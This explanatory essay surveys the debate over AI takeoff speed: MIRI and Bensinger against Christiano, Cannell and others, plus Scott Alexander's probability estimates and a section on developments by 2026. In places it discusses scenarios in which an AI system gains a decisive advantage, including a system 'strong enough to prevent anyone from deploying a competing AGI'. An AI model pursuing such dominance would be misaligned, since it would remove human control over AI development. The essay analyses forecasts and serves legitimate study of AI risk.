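MIRI argues that a fast thinker would find ways to need fewer tests, though it accepts that a mind running 10,000 times faster might not develop technology 10,000 times faster. Google's programmers can test several designs a day, while space probe designers plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. To a very fast AI, every test would seem slow, so it would work more like the probe designers. In the example above, an AI that needed only a fifth as many experiments would finish about 50 times faster instead of 10.

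This reply seems reasonable for fields with good theories and simulations, but much less so for questions like how a drug affects people over ten years. Still, a tenfold speedup would leave human scientists far behind. The objection is therefore a better argument against AI transforming the world overnight than against AI overtaking scientists.

### Uneven abilities

AI may also improve at different parts of science at different times. In 2015, Grace argued that if general intelligence combines many narrow skills that each improve gradually, the combination probably won't improve much faster than its parts. Greenblatt similarly told Bensinger that the more general a task is, the more he expects steady improvement rather than sharp jumps.

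AI could master each scientific skill overnight and still improve smoothly overall. If science consisted of 100 skills and AI mastered ten of them each year, its scientific ability, measured as the average of those skills, would rise smoothly over ten years.

But science may not work like an average. Bensinger cites Soares's argument that someone who understands 90% of how to build a tiny machine doesn't get a machine that is 90% as useful. If a discovery needs all 100 skills, AI could make no discoveries on its own for nine years and then suddenly make many, with most of its skills already well above human level. Real science is presumably somewhere in between, since people can fill in for an AI's missing skills. Progress would then be smoother, because human-AI teams would do much better science before AI could work alone.

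### Cannell's case against a sudden takeoff

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain on LessWrong, argued against the idea of a sudden takeoff in two posts in 2023. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he disputes the assumptions that the brain is inefficient hardware and that the mind is a mess of badly written software. He thinks the brain is much slower than a digital computer, but that its slowness is probably part of what makes it efficient. If he is right, AI can't get far ahead just by fixing evolution's mistakes. It also needs a lot more chips and energy, which take time to build.

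This directly challenges Bensinger's claim that human brains are full of inefficiencies. One reply is that an AI doesn't have to be efficient to surpass humans. A commenter suggested that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". Others pointed out that better algorithms could make AI much more capable without new hardware, so the efficiency of the brain's hardware doesn't settle the question.

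In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues against the idea of an AI going from one human's ability to a whole civilization's within days or hours, and he cites Bensinger's claim as a recent variant. But Bensinger allows for a few years, which is enough time to build a lot of data centers. He could still be right that we won't have decades, even if Cannell is right about days and hours.

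### Scott Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander gives probabilities for different takeoff speeds in *My AI Opinions*, which Bensinger doesn't do in his list of reasons. Alexander estimates the time from AGI, which he defines as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, to AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, a 50% chance that it takes less than four years, and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten.

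His main reason is that AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many domains, and he thinks the distance from expert to genius is smaller. Self-improvement could speed up progress further. He also mentions two possible obstacles. Computing power could run short, and AI has plenty of human work to learn from but no examples of work beyond the human level. AlphaGo's successors got around the lack of examples by playing against themselves, and mathematicians can check proofs by computer, but it is less clear what an AI could use instead in biology.

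Alexander's numbers strongly support "we won't have decades" but give much less support to "immediately". They leave a 25% chance that the gap lasts 10 years or more, which would probably be long enough to make Bensinger more hopeful. But Bensinger's gap starts at a higher threshold than Alexander's. An AI that could do 90% of office jobs might still be a poor scientist, so the gap should be shorter when measured from Bensinger's starting point.

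Alexander thinks AI could surpass every human scientist several years before it can transform the world. His median estimate is that it will take 10 years to get from AGI to an AI that could, given its own labs and factories, produce a century of technological progress in a year. He gives a 25% chance that this takes 50 years or more, partly because new technology usually needs a lot of people tinkering with the old one.

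## His side of the dispute with Paul Christiano

*Takeoff speeds*, by Paul Christiano (2018), is the best-known case for a gradual takeoff. Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI at the time, thinks AI will transform the economy before anyone builds a system that is overwhelmingly superhuman. Bensinger has responded to him several times, sometimes speaking for himself and sometimes passing on what Soares, Yudkowsky or MIRI researchers in general think.

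### What Christiano means by "slow"

Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Without that ordering, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year.

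To double in n years, output has to grow each year by an average of

2^(1/n) − 1

World output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, and in one year if it grows 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes about 23 years.

Because the 19% is an average, a slow takeoff can begin with nearly normal growth. If output grew by 5%, 10%, 20% and 44% in successive years, it would double over the four years, and it could double again in the fifth. Growth would then have gone from 5%, a good year, to the fastest in history within five years. LessWrong writer Raemon objects to the name in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, where a commenter says that people take "slow" as a reason for optimism because it suggests there will be time to fix things. Christiano warned that the process would last only a few years and that people could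 easily fail to prepare.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. He also thinks this AGI would affect the world almost as much. He thinks the history of technology fits this pattern very well, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

He considers the gap between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of ours, but chimpanzees have far less than a third of our ability with technology. If AI develops the same way, the last system before AGI might be nearly useless. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas developers will try hard to make every system useful, including those at chimpanzee level.

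He is not certain of any of this. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his figure as about one in three.

### Whether something nearly as good comes first

Bensinger's first response, a 2018 comment on the LessWrong version of Christiano's essay, mostly gives his own view. He begins by criticizing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of takeoff as the transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom calls this transition fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. On that scale, Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be moderate.

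Bensinger thinks neither end of Bostrom's transition matters much for strategy, and he proposes two other thresholds:

- an AI can do technical work as well as an ordinary engineer in some "rich, messy" field of real science;
- an AI is strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a competing AGI.

The first standard is much lower than the elite one he suggested for STEM-level AGI in 2023, so part of any apparent change in his forecasts between those years could come from the higher standard.

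He then says that MIRI and Christiano disagree less about whether takeoff will take months or years than about whether a "proto-AGI" that is nearly as good as AGI in every way that matters strategically will exist beforehand.

Suppose a company builds an AGI that can design new weapons and computer chips. If its rivals already have systems that can do this almost as well, the company has a better product but can't dominate them. If their systems can only help human engineers with paperwork and code, the company may be able to dominate them. Its AGI is equally good in both cases and may take equally long to improve, but the company has a decisive advantage only in the second.

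Bensinger doesn't side with MIRI on everything here. The economist Robin Hanson, an earlier critic of fast takeoff, doubts that AGI will be a distinct product that somebody invents at a particular time and place. Bensinger tends to agree with Hanson, though without much confidence.

Replying to another reader in the same thread, Christiano said he expected months rather than years between AI that is "better than human at everything" and the singularity, when progress becomes explosively fast. But he doubted that this interval mattered, because he expected people to be dead before it started if nobody had solved alignment. He also questioned whether the ability to learn anything would arrive in one step. He said future systems would learn much faster than present ones and master more complicated things, and he saw no reason why these qualities shouldn't improve gradually.

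### Soares's steeper curves

In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), Bensinger mostly relays other people's views, including Yudkowsky's first reaction to an article by Katja Grace, who had also argued that a jump in AI progress was unlikely. Yudkowsky did not see why the speed of human evolution should count for less because evolution "wasn't trying to optimize for STEM ability". He also wanted gradualists to explain whether the history of other technologies shows something about how research turns into results, or only puts the burden of proof on people who expect a jump.

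The rest comes from Soares, who says people usually apply the word "discontinuity" to misreadings of his position. He thinks systems able to rewrite themselves will probably improve in leaps, but he doesn't consider this the central disagreement. He asks whether most of the improvement in early AGI will come from existing systems moving further along their learning curves or from new systems with much steeper curves.

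His examples include Google's search engine and AlphaZero. The search engine's quality rose very steeply between not working and working a little, which is common when a new kind of system first starts to function. AlphaZero's learning curve had no massive jumps, but DeepMind had rebuilt the design of the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol rather than just training it further, and the new system learned much faster.

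Suppose an old system has reached 60 points on a test after gaining one point a month for five years. A new system starts at zero and gains one point an hour. It overtakes the old one in two and a half days, though both improve steadily. Anyone who checks the best score once a month will see a huge jump.

Grace replied that by a discontinuity she means one system doing much better than the previous one. She didn't see why a jump during training would matter unless it produced that result. In the example, the new system does do much better than the previous one, so Soares's picture includes a discontinuity in Grace's sense, even though he dislikes the word. Christiano's objection applies to both versions, because he would expect somebody to have built a cruder, slower-learning form of the new system first.

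Soares also says a new system will sometimes pass all of human knowledge "in an afternoon". Bensinger's claim is much weaker. In 2023 he was willing to call four years "very soon".

### TNT and the Sun

In April 2019, a LessWrong reader asked whether anyone had rebutted Christiano and AI Impacts. Bensinger replied on behalf of his colleagues that they had not had time to write a thorough response, but that this did not mean they agreed. He gave two of the reasons for the dispute.

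In 2019, Bensinger reported that some people at MIRI, including Soares, suspected the world might already be in a *hardware overhang*, meaning that enough computing power for AGI exists and only the right method is missing. If they were right, whoever found the method could use it at full strength immediately. Without an overhang, developers would have to wait for more chips, and they would probably build and sell weaker versions in the meantime. By 2023, Bensinger was writing as his own view that we "probably" have more than enough computing power.

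The second reason was that MIRI researchers thought AGI was more likely to be novel and to depend on new insights. Bensinger illustrated this with what he called an "unfair caricature", in which two people in the early twentieth century, who don't yet understand nuclear physics, argue about how powerful a nuclear bomb might be. One imagines "TNT 3.0" and expects a modest improvement, while the other imagines a small Sun.

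The complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases the energy of well over 10,000 tons of TNT. Past improvements in explosives would not have suggested that figure, because the energy comes from a different process. But Bensinger said explicitly that he was not arguing that AGI would be sudden because nuclear weapons were. The analogy explains why the two sides expect such different things, but it doesn't show which of them is right about AGI. Christiano had already written that he would be fairly convinced if the arguments for fast takeoff were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be a sudden jump.

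### The Wright brothers

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally argued at length in September 2021, in written discussions that Bensinger and several others joined. Christiano said the Wright brothers' plane had to get much better before it mattered, and that this was closely related to why so few people had been working on flight.

Bensinger asked whether Christiano meant that the brothers captured little of the value of their invention and that everyone could see it coming. He offered two "maybe-wrong" interpretations. In Yudkowsky's view, the brothers knew a secret, something important that few others had discovered. In Christiano's view, everyone knew roughly where the discovery lay and that it wouldn't make them rich.

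Yudkowsky answered that Christiano's view allows for a secret, but only in a tiny industry where the invention is worth almost nothing at first. Christiano said that valuable things usually take a lot of work to make and that larger rewards lead more people to do the work, so a small team is unlikely to find one idea that transforms a field as large as AI. Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but he thought Christiano also needed to show that AGI would cost something like $100 billion, and that several companies would get large benefits from spending $10 billion first.

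Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explained that the example hadn't settled anything because Yudkowsky compares the first flight to the arrival of AGI, which is still to come, while Christiano compares it to something like AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. On Christiano's view, the feeble prototype is already behind us, and AI since then has been at the stage of the aircraft industry.

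In his own argument, Bensinger accepted that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones. But he saw no reason why it should be unimpressive compared with earlier AI, since physics doesn't depend on how much an invention affects people. He argued that the effect of an AI scientist depends on what scientific reasoning can do, and that we can learn almost nothing about that from the first steam engine or the first telescope. He compared gradualists to someone who walks into a bookstore and worries that it won't have books because most stores don't.

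Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the record of other technologies is a sensible starting point when we know few details. He started from about a 5% chance of a sudden leap. He was willing to raise it if AGI depended on something comparable to entirely new physics, but he doubted that it did.

Bayes' rule shows how much that doubt matters. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose that what we know about human intelligence is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive in a leap as if it will arrive gradually. The odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%, which is close to Christiano's figure for a fast takeoff (though he was estimating a different event). With a factor of 100, the chance is 84%. Bensinger's bookstore comparison implies that the factor is so large that the starting point hardly matters. But people have only one case of general intelligence from which to estimate the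 factor, and they disagree about how sudden that case was.

Richard Ngo, another participant, thought people could still learn from history that great leaps of insight are rare and that people tend to exaggerate how different new technologies are. Bensinger replied that even rough physics would be a much better guide to a bomb's power than history. This is a fair answer about bombs, but Ngo's first point is about which route inventors find, which affects how likely a leap is.

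Bensinger said his objection would be weaker against someone who had studied GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and concluded that it was doing basically what humans do on a smaller scale. He disagreed with that conclusion, but it didn't confuse him, and he considered this the right kind of evidence.

### The footnote of 2023

In a footnote to *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger says that, as he understands it, Christiano doesn't expect much time between human-level science and superintelligence either, but is betting on "a bunch of decades" between GPT-4 and AI that can do science at a human level.

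Christiano's 2018 comment supports the first half, with one qualification. His "months rather than years" start when AI is better than people at everything, which is a higher bar than matching them at science. An AI might take a few years to get from the lower bar to the higher one. Even so, Christiano didn't expect slower progress than Bensinger at the highest levels of capability. Bensinger would be comfortable with an interval of a few years, and Christiano's was shorter.

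The second half doesn't follow from Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, which requires one doubling to come before another but sets no date for either. The path from 5% growth to 100% described above takes only five years, and Christiano expected the gap between AI that produces 50% growth and AI that produces 100% growth to last years rather than decades. He could still have held long timelines for other reasons.

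The two men therefore mostly agree about what happens after AI can do science at a human level. They still disagree about how many years it will take to get there and how much AI will change the world in the meantime.

These two questions are connected because a short timeline leaves little time for a four-year doubling. Suppose STEM-level AGI arrives in 2028, the earlier of Bensinger's dates, and world output doubles during 2029. For takeoff to be slow, output must also double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If AGI arrived in 2038, there would be plenty of time for a four-year doubling.

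In another exchange, Bensinger explained why he thought Yudkowsky would give slow takeoff a probability far below 30%. For slow takeoff to happen, AI would have to become good enough to double the economy without leading to superintelligence within four years, companies would have to use it widely, and regulators would have to let them. He warned that he was probably getting some details of Yudkowsky's view wrong. The argument shows a weakness in Christiano's measure. Even if the technology improved smoothly, takeoff could count as "fast" because regulators were slow to allow useful AI into hospitals and factories.

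### What has happened by 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, although nobody has built a system that people agree to call AGI. This favors Christiano, who expected weaker AI to become very useful before AGI arrived. Today's AI is also useful in AI development, where a proto-AGI would matter most.

AI companies' use of AI to write code doesn't refute MIRI's position, however. In his 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky sketched a path to disaster in which an AI company uses its own AI to help build other AIs before anything dramatic happens. The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If writing code were 30% of the work and AI made it instantaneous, the rest would still take 70% of the time. And world output, which Christiano chose as his measure, is nowhere near doubling in four years. That fits Yudkowsky's expectation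 that growth will look ordinary until very late, but it also fits a slow takeoff that has barely started.

Competition between AI companies could provide another test. Christiano's view implies that the leader should have close rivals, so a short lead would support it. A developer with a secret method might instead be far ahead of everyone.

Whether a lead is short depends on the speed of takeoff, though. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If AI takes four years to go from human-level science to far beyond it, the lead is only about 6% of that time. If AI takes one month, the leader finishes before its rival starts. A rival can also stay close by copying methods it could not have invented.

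The size of the lead would be even less informative if AGI comes from a different kind of system. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a future type of AI unlike today's language models might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. The AI 2027 scenario, which extends current methods, has millions of person-years of research over the same range. This is a modern version of Soares's steeper curve, and no measurement of language models can rule it out. But each year that language models keep improving makes it somewhat more likely that they will reach AGI before anyone finds the other method.

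Critics think MIRI's argument still depends on a jump of this kind. Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, withdrew some of her wording in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. But she maintained that the book's scenario makes no sense without a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

Bensinger's writing since 2024 bears only indirectly on whether language models have moved him toward Christiano. His 2024 warning to Aschenbrenner about computing power resembles the 2019 argument about hardware overhang. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he disputes the idea that everything will be fine as long as AI capabilities stay on trend. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that he had never argued this. Bensinger argued that a race to superintelligence needs many things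 to go right, and that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they all will. He can make that argument even if Christiano is right that progress will be smooth.
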